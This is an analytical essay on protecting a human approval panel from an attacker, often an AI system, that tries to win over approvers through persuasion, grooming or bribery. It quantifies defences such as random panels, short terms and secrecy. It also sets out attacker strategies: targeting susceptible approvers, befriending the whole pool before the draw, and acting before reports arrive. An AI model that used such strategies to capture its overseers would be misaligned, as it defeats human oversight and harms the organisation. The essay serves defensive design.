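If the attacker approaches all 60 people at once, any report comes too late to prevent the other attempts. The attack succeeds 31.7% of the time, the same as against a known panel with no reporting. Drawing a new panel wouldn't help, since the attacker would have captured about 24 of the 60 people. But if any report leads the organisation to cancel the request, the attack succeeds only about 1.6% of the time, because 60 approaches rarely go unreported.

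For an AI attacker, simultaneous approaches deserve more attention than one-by-one approaches, and the speed of reporting then matters. In the company study, about 10% of reports arrived within 5 minutes of the email, 20% within 15 minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. If we apply those delays to 60 simultaneous approaches with a report rate of 5%, there is a 45% chance that someone reports within 15 minutes. An attacker that needs only 15 minutes would therefore finish before the first report more often than not. A waiting period between the last approval and the action would give slower reports time to arrive.

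Some reports may also come from people the attacker has already captured. In the company study, 6% of the employees who fell for an email and received no explanation reported it straight afterwards because they realised what had happened. If each captured approver has a 6% chance of doing the same, three of them all stay quiet 83% of the time, but 12 of them only 48%. This would lower the attacker's chance to about 24% against the known panel and 0.6% against the random draw. The adjustment applies to people the attacker has deceived, since someone who has taken a bribe has good reason to keep quiet.

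### Attempts that nobody recognises

People can report only what strikes them as wrong. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) examines romance-baiting, a scam in which the scammer befriends or courts a victim by text message for weeks before suggesting a fraudulent investment. In the experiment, participants chatted for a week with one human and one AI agent without knowing that either was an AI. Some had moments of doubt, but simple excuses reassured almost all of them. When the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one, because they had noticed oddities that they had earlier explained away.

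Automatic filters did no better. Gressel and colleagues generated 250 week-long romance-baiting dialogues and ran three commercial content filters on them. None of the filters correctly detected any of the dialogues, although the best of the three flagged 98% of dialogues from a tax scam, which relies on threats. The early stages of romance-baiting consist of friendly conversation, which contains nothing for a filter to flag.

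False statements don't reliably expose an attacker either. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) checked the factual claims that AI and human persuaders made in thousands of conversations. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

The risk of being reported gives the random draw an advantage only if the attacker has to do something recognisable before it knows who is on the panel. If befriending someone carries no risk of a report and only the final request does, the attacker can befriend all 60 people, wait for the draw, and make its request only to the five who are chosen. It then exposes itself to five people instead of thirty, and its chance of success goes back up to 29%.

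Keeping the panel secret restores some of the protection, since the attacker must then make its request to people who may have no vote. Befriending the whole pool also takes a lot of conversation, which costs money even for an AI attacker. People who had worked inside scam operations told Gressel and colleagues that cost was still the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked workers were cheaper than access to AI models.

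### Reports that depend on one another

The formula treats each target's decision to report as independent of the others. But if the attacker uses the same approach on everyone, its quality affects every target's decision. The eight emails in the company study went to the same 14,733 people and drew between 832 and 2,538 reports each.

Suppose half of all attackers have an approach that nobody reports, and the other half have one with a report rate of 10%. The average is still 5%. The first kind of attacker always reaches 12 captures, and the second does so 6.9% of the time. The overall chance of reaching 12 is therefore 53% instead of 24%, and P(capture) for the random draw is 2.7%. An attacker can also make it more likely that its approach will go unreported by testing it on people outside the organisation, who have no way to warn the panel.

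Reporting also varies from person to person. In Hydari and colleagues' data, staff who had reported one simulated email reported the next one 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else. In the company study, 29% of employees reported at least one of the eight emails, but about 54% would have done so if all employees had been equally likely to report each email.

In a small pool this concentration can help the defender. Suppose that 3 of the 60 people report every attempt and the other 57 never do, which again averages 5%. An attacker that approaches 30 people at random avoids all three only 12% of the time, compared with 21% if everyone were equally likely to report. But an attacker that can identify those three leaves them out and is never reported. An organisation that relies on a few vigilant people should avoid giving them titles that identify them to outsiders.

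### How often persuasion works

All the calculations above used a success rate of 40%. Measured rates range from about 1% to nearly 50%, depending mostly on what the researchers asked people to do and how long they had to persuade them.

Single messages have some of the lowest success rates. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* gives median click rates from Verizon's latest report of 1.4% for simulated phishing emails and 2% for phone-based attempts. Verizon (2026) puts the rate of successful clicks 40% higher for phone-based attempts.

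The week-long experiment by Gressel and colleagues is closer to what an attacker would do to an approver. Of 32 people who enrolled, 22 finished. Each spent at least 15 minutes a day texting with an AI agent and at least 15 with a human partner, both of whom followed a seven-day plan based on real scammers' playbooks. On the seventh day, each partner tried to persuade the participant to install a harmless app. The AI agent succeeded with 46% of participants and the human partners with 18%. Participants also reported trusting the AI agent more and sent it at least 70% of their messages.

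With 22 participants, those percentages correspond to about ten people and four people. The 95% confidence interval for ten out of 22 runs from 27% to 65%. Over that range, P(capture) for a known panel of five with no reporting rises from 13% to 76%. If we count the ten people who dropped out as failures, the AI agent's rate falls to about 31%. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, and they recommended a different app from the AI agent, so both factors may have contributed to the gap in results. The AI agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which much stronger models have since replaced.

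Hackenburg and colleagues ran a far larger study, with 18,978 conversations involving 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or human persuader, and rated it again. The first experiment included 56 elite competitive debaters, who had chosen the topics and been paid to research them. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

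The fourth experiment involved real money. After talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to a children's charity. The AI raised donations by 21 pence per person compared with a neutral conversation, and the fundraisers raised them by about 7 pence.

The AI's advantage came with speed and volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. An organisation could set the same limits for any AI system that can message its approvers, although they might not hinder an attacker with months to spare very much.

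The table below shows what each rate would mean for a known panel of five if it applied to approvers and nobody reported anything.

| Source | Approach | What counted as success | Success rate | P(capture) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | One email | Clicking a link | 1.4% | 0.003% |
| *Phishing in Organizations* | One email | A dangerous action, such as entering a password | 4.1% | 0.07% |
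| Hydari and colleagues | One email | Clicking a link | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| Gressel and colleagues, human partner | A week of texting | Installing a harmless app | 18% | 4.4% |
| Gressel and colleagues, AI partner | A week of texting | Installing a harmless app | 46% | 43% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, AI persuader | One text conversation | An opponent coming to support a policy | 48% | 46% |

Requiring the attacker to capture three of five approvers magnifies differences in persuasive skill. The AI partner's success rate was about two and a half times the human partner's, but its chance of capturing the panel is almost ten times as high.

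None of these successes is the same as approving a forbidden action. A participant who installs an app loses nothing and breaks no rule. Changing one's rating of a policy is even easier, since nobody is responsible for the result. An approver knows the request is supposed to face scrutiny, puts their name to the decision and may lose their job over it. I therefore expect the success rate for open persuasion to be well below 46%.

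The gap is smaller if the attacker disguises the request. An approver who believes a payment is legitimate doesn't feel they are breaking a rule, so approving it for a trusted contact may feel much like installing the app. Real attackers can also use bribes and threats and take more than a week, none of which an ethics board would allow.

A single average also hides how people differ. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from an AI persuader. About half barely changed their opinion. The rest changed theirs considerably at first, then moved partway back toward their original view.

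How much people differ in susceptibility affects how much a second attempt on the same person helps. If everyone has a 0.4 chance of giving in each time, at least one of two attempts succeeds 64% of the time. If half the people have a 0.8 chance and the other half can't be moved, the first attempt still succeeds 40% of the time, but a second raises the total to only 48%. After failing with one person, an attacker may do better to approach someone new, though this again exposes it to more people.

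### How long persuasion lasts

An attacker that captures people before a draw needs them to stay captured until the panel votes. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 participants from their first three experiments rate their opinions again, 5 to 10 months after the conversation. The AI's effect on these people had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14% of the original. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate about four and a half months later.

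If captured approvers lapsed at the same rate, the attacker would have fewer than two of the 12 left by a draw several months later, and P(capture) would fall from 5.6% to about 0.02%. This estimate is rough because an average effect of 14% could mean that one person in seven stayed fully persuaded or that everyone kept a small part of the change. The attacker would keep votes only in the first case.

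The participants had also had just one conversation, typically of about 14 minutes, with a stranger who then disappeared. An attacker can stay in touch with the people it has won over, but this gives each of them more chances to become suspicious. Some kinds of capture don't fade. If an approver has accepted a bribe, the attacker can still threaten to reveal it ten months later.

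## What changes when some approvers are easier to win over than others?

An attacker that can tell who is susceptible can capture more approvers than the average success rate implies. Suppose, for illustration, that attempts succeed 60% of the time on 15 of the 60 people in the pool and 10% of the time on the other 45. The average success rate is 22.5%, so an attacker that makes 20 attempts on people chosen at random can expect 4.5 captures. An attacker that knows who the 15 are can approach them first, spend its last five attempts on the others, and expect 15 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.1 = 9.5 captures.

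P(capture) depends mainly on how many trios of captured people the pool contains. With targeted attempts, the expected number is:

- Three easy targets: 455 trios × 0.6³ = 98.28.
- Two easy and one hard: 105 × 5 × 0.6² × 0.1 = 18.9.
- One easy and two hard: 15 × 10 × 0.6 × 0.1² = 0.9.
- Three hard: 10 × 0.1³ = 0.01.

That makes an average of 118.09 captured trios out of the 34,220 in the pool. A panel of five contains ten trios, so the expected number of captured trios on it is 10 × 118.09 / 34,220, or 0.035. Some panels contain more than one captured trio, so P(capture) is lower, at 2.8%. If the attacker approaches approvers at random instead, the average falls to 12.4 captured trios and P(capture) to 0.33%. Knowing whom to approach doubles the number of captured approvers and makes capturing the panel more than eight times as likely.

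If the organisation removes the 15 from the pool, 20 attempts on the remaining 45 people yield two captures on average, and P(capture) falls to 0.08%. The smaller pool makes each captured person more likely to get a seat, but the attacker captures far fewer people.

| Pool and attacker, with 20 attempts | Expected captures | P(capture) |
|---|---|---|
| 60 people, attempts at random | 4.5 | 0.33% |
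| 60 people, attacker finds 10 of the 15 easy targets | 7 | 1.1% |
| 60 people, attacker finds all 15 | 9.5 | 2.8% |
| 45 people, all 15 removed | 2 | 0.08% |
| 45 people, 10 of the 15 removed and 5 others by mistake | 4.5 | 0.70% |

The last row assumes that the attacker knows which five easy targets the organisation missed. Missing those five makes the risk about nine times what it would be after perfect screening. Screening also carries a risk, because a written list of the 15 would be useful to the attacker.

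The average chance of persuading an approver is adequate for estimating P(capture) when the attacker can't choose whom to approach. If the attacker approaches all 60 people before the draw, or waits and approaches all five panel members, P(capture) is 7.7%. Using the average of 0.225 for everyone gives 7.9%.

### How far to shrink the pool

Removing the weakest 15 people helps, but if the organisation kept going until only its five most trustworthy people were left, the attacker would know who was on the panel. The figures below are for pools in which every attempt, including a repeat attempt on the same person, has a 0.1 chance of success. The attacker has 20 attempts and, after trying everyone, goes back to those who refused.

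| People in the pool | P(capture) |
|---|---|
| 60 | 0.03% |
| 45 | 0.08% |
| 30 | 0.25% |
| 20 | 0.86% |
| 10 | 6.4% |
| 5 | 32% |

A fixed panel of five approvers who are all hard to win over is far more dangerous than a panel drawn at random from a pool of 60 that includes all the easy ones. Repeated attempts probably work less well in practice than assumed here, so 32% is likely too high, but it is clear enough that the fixed panel is the more dangerous of the two.

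Removing people therefore helps only if they are noticeably easier to persuade than those who stay. In the example, the organisation breaks even on removing the 15 if the attacker's success rate with them is about 0.15. Below that rate, it does better to keep them, even though the attacker will approach them first.

### The secure-team game

Laszka, Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Managing the weakest link*, studied this conflict as a game between two players. Alice, a project manager, must share a secret with a team chosen from her organisation. Eve, a spy, can try to bribe one employee for the secret but doesn't know who is on the team.

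The game uses prices where the calculations above used success rates, but the two are closely related. *The Complexity of Online Bribery in Sequential Elections*, a 2019 paper on the theory of bribery, points out that a voter's "price" may be cash, the effort of sending campaign workers to the voter's door, or the risk to the briber. Here, the price can be the average number of attempts needed to win an approver over, which is ten at a success rate of 0.1 and fewer than two at 0.6.

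In the game, N employees are qualified and Alice needs n of them. (The paper writes k for the team size, but here k is the threshold.) The secret is worth V. Employee i reveals the secret for any bribe of at least their price, Tᵢ. Nobody knows the exact price, but both players know how likely each possible price is. Eve picks one employee to bribe and an amount b.

| What happens | Alice's payoff | Eve's payoff |
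|---|---|---|
| The employee is on the team and b is at least the price | −V | V − b |
| The employee is not on the team, or b is below the price | 0 | −b |

Eve loses the bribe even when the employee refuses it or knows nothing.

Alice may choose her team at random. Because Eve targets only one person, all that matters about Alice's method is each employee's chance aᵢ of being on the team, and these chances add up to n. Eve's expected profit from offering b to employee i is

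aᵢ × V × P(Tᵢ ≤ b) − b.

Eve's best response is to find the most profitable bribe for each employee and then bribe the employee who yields the largest profit. Alice's best response to a given plan by Eve is to pick the n employees Eve is least likely to target and bribe successfully.

An equilibrium is a pair of plans in which neither player could do better by changing only their own. Laszka and colleagues prove that, in any equilibrium, the most Eve can gain by bribing an employee is the same for every employee who isn't certain to be on the team. If she could gain more from Bob than from Carol, she would never bribe Carol, so Alice could safely give Carol a larger chance of a place and reduce the chances of the people Eve does target. Alice can keep improving this way until the gains are equal. Eve can gain no more from employees who are certain to be on the team than from the others.

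The main result is that Alice must give everyone a non-zero chance of being on the team, including the people who are easiest to bribe, unless Eve has no reason to attack. An employee with no chance would offer Eve zero profit, and because every employee offers her the same profit, no employee would then be worth bribing.

Eve also has to be unpredictable. In equilibrium, she spreads her bribes so that each employee who might or might not be on the team is equally likely to be targeted and successfully bribed. If one of them were more likely to be bribed than the others, Alice would leave that person off the team.

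### A worked example with prices

The equilibrium is easy to calculate when each price is equally likely to lie anywhere between a minimum and a maximum hᵢ, with hᵢ below V. Eve's profit changes in a straight line as her offer rises from the minimum to the maximum, so her best offer is either nothing or hᵢ. Offering hᵢ is profitable only if aᵢ × V is greater than hᵢ. Alice can therefore make every bribe unprofitable if n is no larger than the sum of all the hᵢ divided by V.

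Suppose 15 of the 60 employees have a maximum price of £20,000, the other 45 have a maximum price of £100,000, and the team has five members. (These prices are illustrative.) The maximum prices add up to £4.8 million, so Alice can deter Eve completely as long as the secret is worth no more than £4.8 million / 5 = £960,000.

Now suppose the secret is worth £1.2 million. Eve's profit from each employee is aᵢ × £1.2 million − hᵢ. Her profits from all 60 employees add up to 5 × £1.2 million − £4.8 million = £1.2 million, or £20,000 per employee when Alice makes them equal. Each cheap employee then has a (20,000 + 20,000) / 1,200,000 = 3.3% chance of being on the team, and each expensive one has a 10% chance.

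| How Alice draws the team | Chance for a cheap employee | Chance for an expensive employee | Eve's profit at £1.2 million | Largest secret that is safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal chances | 8.3% | 8.3% | £80,000 | £240,000 |
| Cheap employees excluded | 0 | 11.1% | £33,333 | £900,000 |
| Equilibrium weights | 3.3% | 10% | £20,000 | £960,000 |

Excluding the employees who are easy to persuade provides most of the protection. But it also raises everyone else's chance of being on the team from 10% to 11.1%, which makes each of them a better target. Giving the easily persuaded employees a small chance of being chosen leads Eve to spend some of her effort on people who probably know nothing.

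The weights protect Alice mainly by deterring Eve. Once the secret is valuable enough for Eve to attack anyway, she offers the full hᵢ, which always works on a team member, and she picks each of the 60 people equally often. The secret leaks with probability 5/60, or 8.3%, which is no better than under equal chances. Laszka and colleagues conclude that Alice's only defence is then the randomness of the selection. Alice's expected loss jumps from zero to about £80,000 as the value of the secret passes £960,000.

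These results assume that both players know the price distributions. Laszka and colleagues assume that the defender has some indicator of trustworthiness, and they cite research on warning signs that preceded espionage and sabotage. No organisation could estimate its employees' prices closely enough to distinguish a 3.3% chance from a 2% chance. The more usable lesson is to give people of doubtful trustworthiness a lower chance of selection while keeping the panel unpredictable.

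### When Eve needs three people

The proofs cover an attacker who needs one person and can target only one. Laszka and colleagues justify this limit by saying that Eve, the attacker, wants to stay covert, and they leave attacks on several targets to future work. *Secure Team Composition to Thwart Insider Threats and Cyber-Espionage* (Laszka, Johnson and colleagues, 2014) is an extended journal version, also about bribing a project team member. The calculations below apply the idea to a 3-of-5 panel as examples and don't prove anything about other panels.

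With a threshold of three, each person's chance of selection no longer determines the risk. Suppose the organisation divides its 60 people into 12 permanent teams of five and picks a team at random. Each person has a 1-in-12 chance of serving, just as in an ordinary draw. But an attacker that captures three members of one team wins whenever that team is picked, or 8.3% of the time. In an ordinary draw, capturing three people gives the attacker only a 0.03% chance of winning. The organisation therefore has to control who serves together as well as how often each person serves.

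The organisation can do this by capping the number of easy targets on each panel. In the earlier example, suppose it draws one panel member from the 15 people with a success rate of 0.6 and four from the other 45. An easy target's chance of serving is then 1/15, or 6.7%, only slightly below the 8.3% of an equal draw. But the attacker now has to capture at least two hard targets. Its best plan is to make 6 of its 20 attempts on the easy group and 14 on the hard group.

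| Selection rule | Chance for an easy target | P(capture) with the attacker's best 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Equal draw from all 60 | 8.3% | 2.8% |
| Exactly one seat for the 15 easy targets | 6.7% | 0.14% |
| Easy targets excluded | 0 | 0.076% |
| One seat for the easy targets in a fifth of draws, otherwise none | 1.3% | 0.067% |

The last rule is slightly safer than excluding the 15, so the advice to give everyone some chance holds in this example, but the improvement is so small that an organisation could reasonably ignore it. The cap is more useful because it cuts the risk of the equal draw by a factor of about 20 while letting everyone serve. It works only if the organisation correctly identifies who belongs in the easy group.

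A higher threshold also changes how a briber spends money. Suppose everyone's maximum price is £100,000, all 60 people are equally likely to be drawn, and Eve must pay before the draw. If she needs one panel member, a single bribe becomes profitable once success is worth more than £1.2 million. If she needs three, bribing exactly three people succeeds so rarely that success would have to be worth about £1 billion. Her best plan is to bribe around 43 people, which costs £4.3 million and works 87% of the time, so she breaks even if success is worth about £5 million. Bribery on that scale would be hard to hide, because if each approach has a 5% chance of being reported, there is only an 11% chance that all 43 go unreported.

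Much of that protection disappears if Eve can pay after the draw. She could promise £100,000 to anyone who ends up on the panel and approves her request, and would never owe more than £500,000. The game rules this out by making her pay before the draw.

### Are many small votes cheaper to buy?

A result from research on online voting seems to count against large panels. Members of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) usually vote in proportion to the digital tokens they own. In *DAO Decentralization*, Austgen, Fábrega and colleagues (2023) remark that an outsider who needs a fixed number of tokens can buy the votes more cheaply from many small holders than from a few large ones, because a large holder is more likely to decide the outcome and therefore gives up more by selling.

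The claim that small holders are cheaper to bribe is a remark in the paper, not a theorem. Under the paper's theorem on outside bribery, a briber has to corrupt more people as a DAO becomes more decentralised. The paper also states elsewhere that the cost of bribery rises with decentralisation, which is hard to reconcile with the remark. The paper's successor, *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025), still argues that the briber needs many small holders, but its main discussion of bribery doesn't repeat the claim that they are cheaper to bribe.

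Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2025), in *B-Privacy*, give a formula that helps to settle when the remark is true. In their model, a voter who opposes the briber sells for any bribe of at least

Δ × U / α.

U is how much the voter values the outcome they prefer. Δ is the voter's pivotality, which is how much their vote changes the probability of that outcome. α is how much obeying the briber raises the voter's chance of being paid, and it equals 1 if the briber can see every vote.

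A vote becomes cheaper to buy as it becomes less likely to affect the outcome. But in simulations based on real DAO votes, Breckenridge and colleagues found that the cheapest bribery strategy they tried mainly targeted the largest holders. In one vote, only 29 of the 452 participants received bribes, even when all the votes were public.

The two papers can disagree because they treat U differently. Suppose a vote's pivotality is proportional to its tokens. If U is also proportional to tokens, a holder of 100 tokens costs 10,000 times as much as a holder of one, so buying 100 small holders costs a hundredth as much as buying the large one. If everyone has the same U, the two options cost the same, before counting the trouble of contacting 100 people. In the simulations, U doesn't grow with holdings, which favours large holders as targets. Austgen and colleagues' remark holds only if small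 holders care less about the result.

Each approver has one vote, so the nearest equivalent to many small holders is a larger panel. Suppose each approver would accept £10,000 to let a harmful action happen, and each of the others is equally likely to approve or refuse. On a 3-of-5 panel, a vote is decisive 37.5% of the time, so a briber can buy one for £3,750 and the three needed for £11,250. On a 13-of-25 panel, a vote is decisive 16% of the time and costs about £1,600, but the briber needs 13, for a total of about £21,000. The larger panel is therefore more expensive to bribe, but it would lose this advantage if its members cared roughly half as much about the harm because they shared responsibility with more people.

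The claim that approvers are easier to win over when their votes are unlikely to be decisive also assumes that they care only about the outcome. An approver who fears being fired for signing a harmful request has that fear whether or not the vote is decisive, so a larger panel doesn't reduce the persuasion needed to overcome it.

If approvers do care only about the outcome, a briber can win them over even more cheaply. Austgen and colleagues describe an offer that pays each voter a tiny amount for obeying, plus full compensation if that vote is decisive, so everyone gains a little by accepting. On a 3-of-5 panel, all five members then approve, so no single vote is decisive and the briber pays only the tiny amounts. An approver would have to trust the briber to honour the promise, which is why Austgen and colleagues worry about software that enforces such deals automatically.

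Hiding individual votes makes bribery more expensive. If the briber learns only whether the panel approved, α equals Δ, the two cancel, and the price of a vote goes back up to U. In the 3-of-5 example, that is £10,000 instead of £3,750. In simulations by Breckenridge and colleagues, publishing only the winner made bribery 2.9 times as expensive on average as publishing every vote, and 14.2 times as expensive in cases where at least five voters would have to switch sides to change the result. Their model assumes that voters can't prove to the briber how they voted. An office would find this hard to guarantee, because an approver could photograph the screen. The office could still show individual votes only to an auditor, so that approvers remain accountable for what they sign.

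## Can a term end before the attacker has won over the panel?

An attacker that needs months to win someone over may run out of time if the organisation keeps replacing its panel. The attacker can start as soon as it can identify someone as a future approver, which may be long before that person begins to serve, and it has until the panel's last decision.

Suppose grooming takes six months on average, about as long as the Drift thieves took. The organisation announces each panel on the day its three-month term starts. The attacker grooms all five members at once, all of them would eventually give in, and nobody reports anything. These figures, like the others in the running example, are illustrative. The term is half the average grooming time, but the risk depends heavily on how grooming times vary around that average.

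### Why the average grooming time is not enough

The simplest assumption is a constant rate: an approver who has held out so far is as likely to give in tomorrow as on any other day. The chance of holding out for W months is then e^(−W/m), where m is the mean grooming time. With W = 3 and m = 6, the attacker captures each approver with probability 1 − e^(−0.5) = 0.393. For a 3-of-5 panel:

- Exactly three: 10 × 0.393³ × 0.607² = 0.224.
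- Exactly four: 5 × 0.393⁴ × 0.607 = 0.073.
- All five: 0.393⁵ = 0.009.

P(capture) is 0.31.

Now suppose grooming has four stages, such as making contact, becoming friends, asking for a small favour and asking for the vote. Each stage takes 1.5 months on average and ends at a constant rate, so the mean is still six months. An attacker that kept completing stages would complete two in three months on average. The number completed follows the Poisson distribution, which describes how many events occur in a given time when they occur at a constant rate. The chance of completing fewer than four is

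e⁻² × (1 + 2 + 2²/2 + 2³/6) = 0.857.

The attacker therefore captures each approver with probability 0.143, and P(capture) is 0.0214 + 0.0018 + 0.0001, or 0.023.

Both models have the same mean, but the constant-rate model gives a capture probability 13 times as high. It assumes that 15% of approvers give in during the first month, when hardly anyone could have gone through all four stages.

| Window | One approver, constant rate | Panel, constant rate | One approver, four stages | Panel, four stages |
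|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 15% | 2.8% | 0.5% | 0.0001% |
| 3 months | 39% | 31% | 14% | 2.3% |
| 6 months | 63% | 74% | 57% | 62% |
| 12 months | 86% | 98.0% | 96% | 99.9% |

With a one-year window, the four-stage model is slightly worse for the defender because few people take much longer than average to groom. If grooming took exactly six months with everyone, a window would give complete protection if it were shorter than six months and none if it were longer.

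To keep P(capture) below 1%, an organisation could allow a window of more than eleven weeks under the four-stage model, but less than three under the constant-rate model. Nobody has measured which model fits approvers better. The romance-baiting experiment by Gressel and colleagues followed a seven-day plan, which suggests that grooming happens in stages, but also that six months may be far too long an average. In these models, the length of the window matters only relative to the mean grooming time, so if grooming took a week on average, the window would have to be three and a half days to keep P(capture) at 2.3%.

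Assuming that everyone eventually gives in is pessimistic for the defender. If only 40% of approvers would ever give in, P(capture) for a three-month window falls to 3.0% with a constant rate and 0.17% with four stages.

### Grooming a few people at a time

A human attacker may be able to groom only one or two people at once. An attacker who grooms one person at a time, with a constant rate of capture, makes 0.5 captures in three months on average, and the chance of making at least three is 1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.125), or 1.4%. If each capture takes four stages, the attacker would have to complete 12 stages in those three months, when the average is two, and the chance of that is about one in 730,000.

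| People groomed at once | P(capture), constant rate | P(capture), four stages |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 19% | 0.37% |
| 5 | 31% | 2.3% |

(The attacker moves on to another panel member as soon as it captures one, and all windows are three months.)

Short terms are therefore a much better defence against a person with a few contacts than against an AI system that can talk to the whole panel at once. If grooming has stages, an attacker that can hold five conversations at once is some 17,000 times as likely to succeed as one that can hold only one, even if it is no more persuasive in any of them.

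### Notice periods and public pools

Approvers need time to rearrange their work, so an organisation may want to name them in advance. If it announces the panel a month before a three-month term, the attacker's window is four months, and P(capture) rises from 2.3% to 13.6% with four stages and from 31% to 47% with a constant rate.

A yearly rota makes the later panels much easier to capture. Suppose the organisation names four quarterly panels on 1 January. With four stages, the attacker has a 2.3% chance of capturing the first panel by the end of its term, 62% for the second, 97% for the third and 99.9% for the fourth. If the organisation drew each panel on the first day of its quarter, the chance would be 2.3% for each.

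Advance notice does harm only if the attacker learns of it. Chen and Micali describe a version of Algorand for users who are mostly offline, in which they need to take part only rarely and get suitable advance notice. An office could likewise tell members privately a month before they serve and ask them to keep it secret, although their managers would probably have to know.

The attacker also gets more time if the panel stays on after its term. If it stays an extra month to finish its business, P(capture) rises to 13.6%, the same as with a month's notice, so a captured member has a reason to keep asking for more information. *Albatross* (2019), a blockchain design in which members take turns to produce blocks, has a similar weakness. When a member fails to act, the system waits before passing the turn to the next, and each wait is longer than the last, which gives an attacker more time to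 corrupt each successive member.

An organisation can instead give the attacker less time by letting each panel decide dangerous requests only in the first month of its term. With four stages, this cuts P(capture) from 2.3% to about one in a million without any extra draws. But some requests would have to wait two months, so the rule suits deleting an archive better than patching a server.

All of this assumes that grooming starts after the attacker learns who is on the panel. If eligibility is public, for example because every senior engineer can serve and the staff directory lists job titles, the attacker can start before any draw. Suppose it has already taken all 60 people in the pool through the first three stages. After the draw, it only has to take each panel member through the last stage, which lasts 1.5 months on average. A three-month term then gives it a 98% chance of capturing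 the panel. The organisation would have to cut the term to about a week to bring that chance back down to 2.3%.

Keeping the list of eligible people private makes early grooming harder, as does making the pool large enough that befriending everyone is expensive.

### The same race in distributed systems

Engineers of distributed systems face the same problem when a small committee of computers acts for a large network. *Building Blocks of Sharding Blockchain Systems* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) separates the question of when an attacker may choose its targets from that of how quickly it can corrupt them. Under "mild corruption", a target stays honest until a time τ after the attack on it begins. Under "immediate corruption", τ is zero. Committees keep the same members for a period called an epoch. The survey explains that a system has to replace the members at intervals because an attacker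 could otherwise take control of a committee.

If a system reveals a committee only when its epoch begins, τ has to be longer than one epoch. If it reveals the members one epoch ahead, they are exposed for two epochs, so τ has to be longer than two.

The rule gives complete protection because τ is a fixed minimum. Grooming times vary, so an organisation can't safely use the average as τ. With three-month terms and members named one term ahead, the window is six months. If grooming takes six months on average, P(capture) is 62% under the four-stage model. If it takes a year on average, P(capture) is still 2.3%. The rule requires a lower limit on how quickly anyone could be won over, and no such limit is known for people.

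The required delay depends on the design. In *Dynamic Probabilistic Reliable Broadcast*, which assigns a small set of witnesses to each message, the assumed delay can last hours or days. In *Albatross*, an attacker would have to corrupt computers within seconds to keep up with the changing turns.

*ZLB, a Blockchain Tolerating Colluding Majorities* (2023) instead assumes static periods in which no computer changes sides, and requires them to last long enough for the honest computers to discover and replace the faulty ones. This protects the system only if someone can recognise a corrupted member. An office has no reliable way to do that, so it would need to replace its approvers on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects them.

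*Solida* (Abraham, Malkhi and colleagues, 2016) replaces committee members one at a time, with each new member taking the place of the longest-serving one. In an earlier design, new members could not start until the record of their election had settled, so their names were exposed while they waited. *Solida* avoids this wait, but its members are still exposed while they serve.

Algorand can't rely on any delay, because its attacker can corrupt people instantly. Secrecy protects committee members only until they send their first message, and reaching agreement takes several steps, so an attacker could corrupt the whole committee after the first step. Chen and Micali therefore draw a new, independent committee for every step. Members pass no private information to their successors, so an attacker gains nothing by corrupting someone who has finished.

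An office could copy this by having each approver cast one vote and then leave the panel. The vote has to be final, because an attacker could still gain by persuading a member who can change it until the request closes. If the panel sends a request back with questions, new members would vote on the revised version. They would have to read everything from the beginning, and a request that took three rounds would use 15 of the 60 people in the pool.

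*A Lower Bound for Byzantine Agreement and Consensus for Adaptive Adversaries* (2020) mentions another remedy, which ties a member's election to one proposal so that even a corrupted member can't vote for a second one. The office equivalent is a panel drawn for a single request, with no authority over the next, so an attacker gains nothing by winning over its members after they have voted.

### FlipIt

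These conditions treat the attacker's speed as given, but in practice the attacker chooses how much to spend and the defender chooses how often to replace approvers. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for one resource, such as a password. Either player can take control at any time by making a secret move, and learns who was in control only by moving. Each player's benefit is the share of time it controls the resource minus the average cost of its moves.

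In the simplest version, each player moves at regular intervals from a random starting point. Suppose the defender moves every 3 months and the attacker every 6. The attacker moves in half of the defender's intervals, at a random point in the interval, and so keeps control for half of that interval on average. Its share of the time is 1/2 × 1/2, or 25%. In general, if the defender moves at rate α₀ and the attacker at rate α₁:

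| Who moves more often | Attacker's share of the time |
|---|---|
| The defender (α₀ ≥ α₁) | α₁ / (2α₀) |
| The attacker (α₁ ≥ α₀) | 1 − α₀ / (2α₁) |

If the attacker moved every month instead, it would have control 83% of the time.

The costs determine how often it is worth moving. Suppose a move costs the defender the value of one month of control and costs the attacker the value of 1.5 months. In equilibrium, the defender moves every 3 months and the attacker every 4.5. The attacker controls the resource a third of the time, but its moves cost as much as that control is worth, so its net benefit is zero. The defender controls the resource the other two-thirds of the time and spends half the value of that control on moves.

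The defender can do better by moving slightly more often than every 3 months. The attacker can then expect less than 1.5 months of control from each move, which is less than the move costs, so its best plan is to stop. In general, van Dijk and colleagues show that a defender forces out an attacker whose moves cost k₁ by moving at a rate above 1/(2k₁). This isn't an equilibrium, because once the attacker has stopped, the defender would do better by stopping too. A defender who wants to keep the attacker out therefore has to commit to the schedule, for example through a written rotation policy, and keep to it even when nothing seems to be happening.

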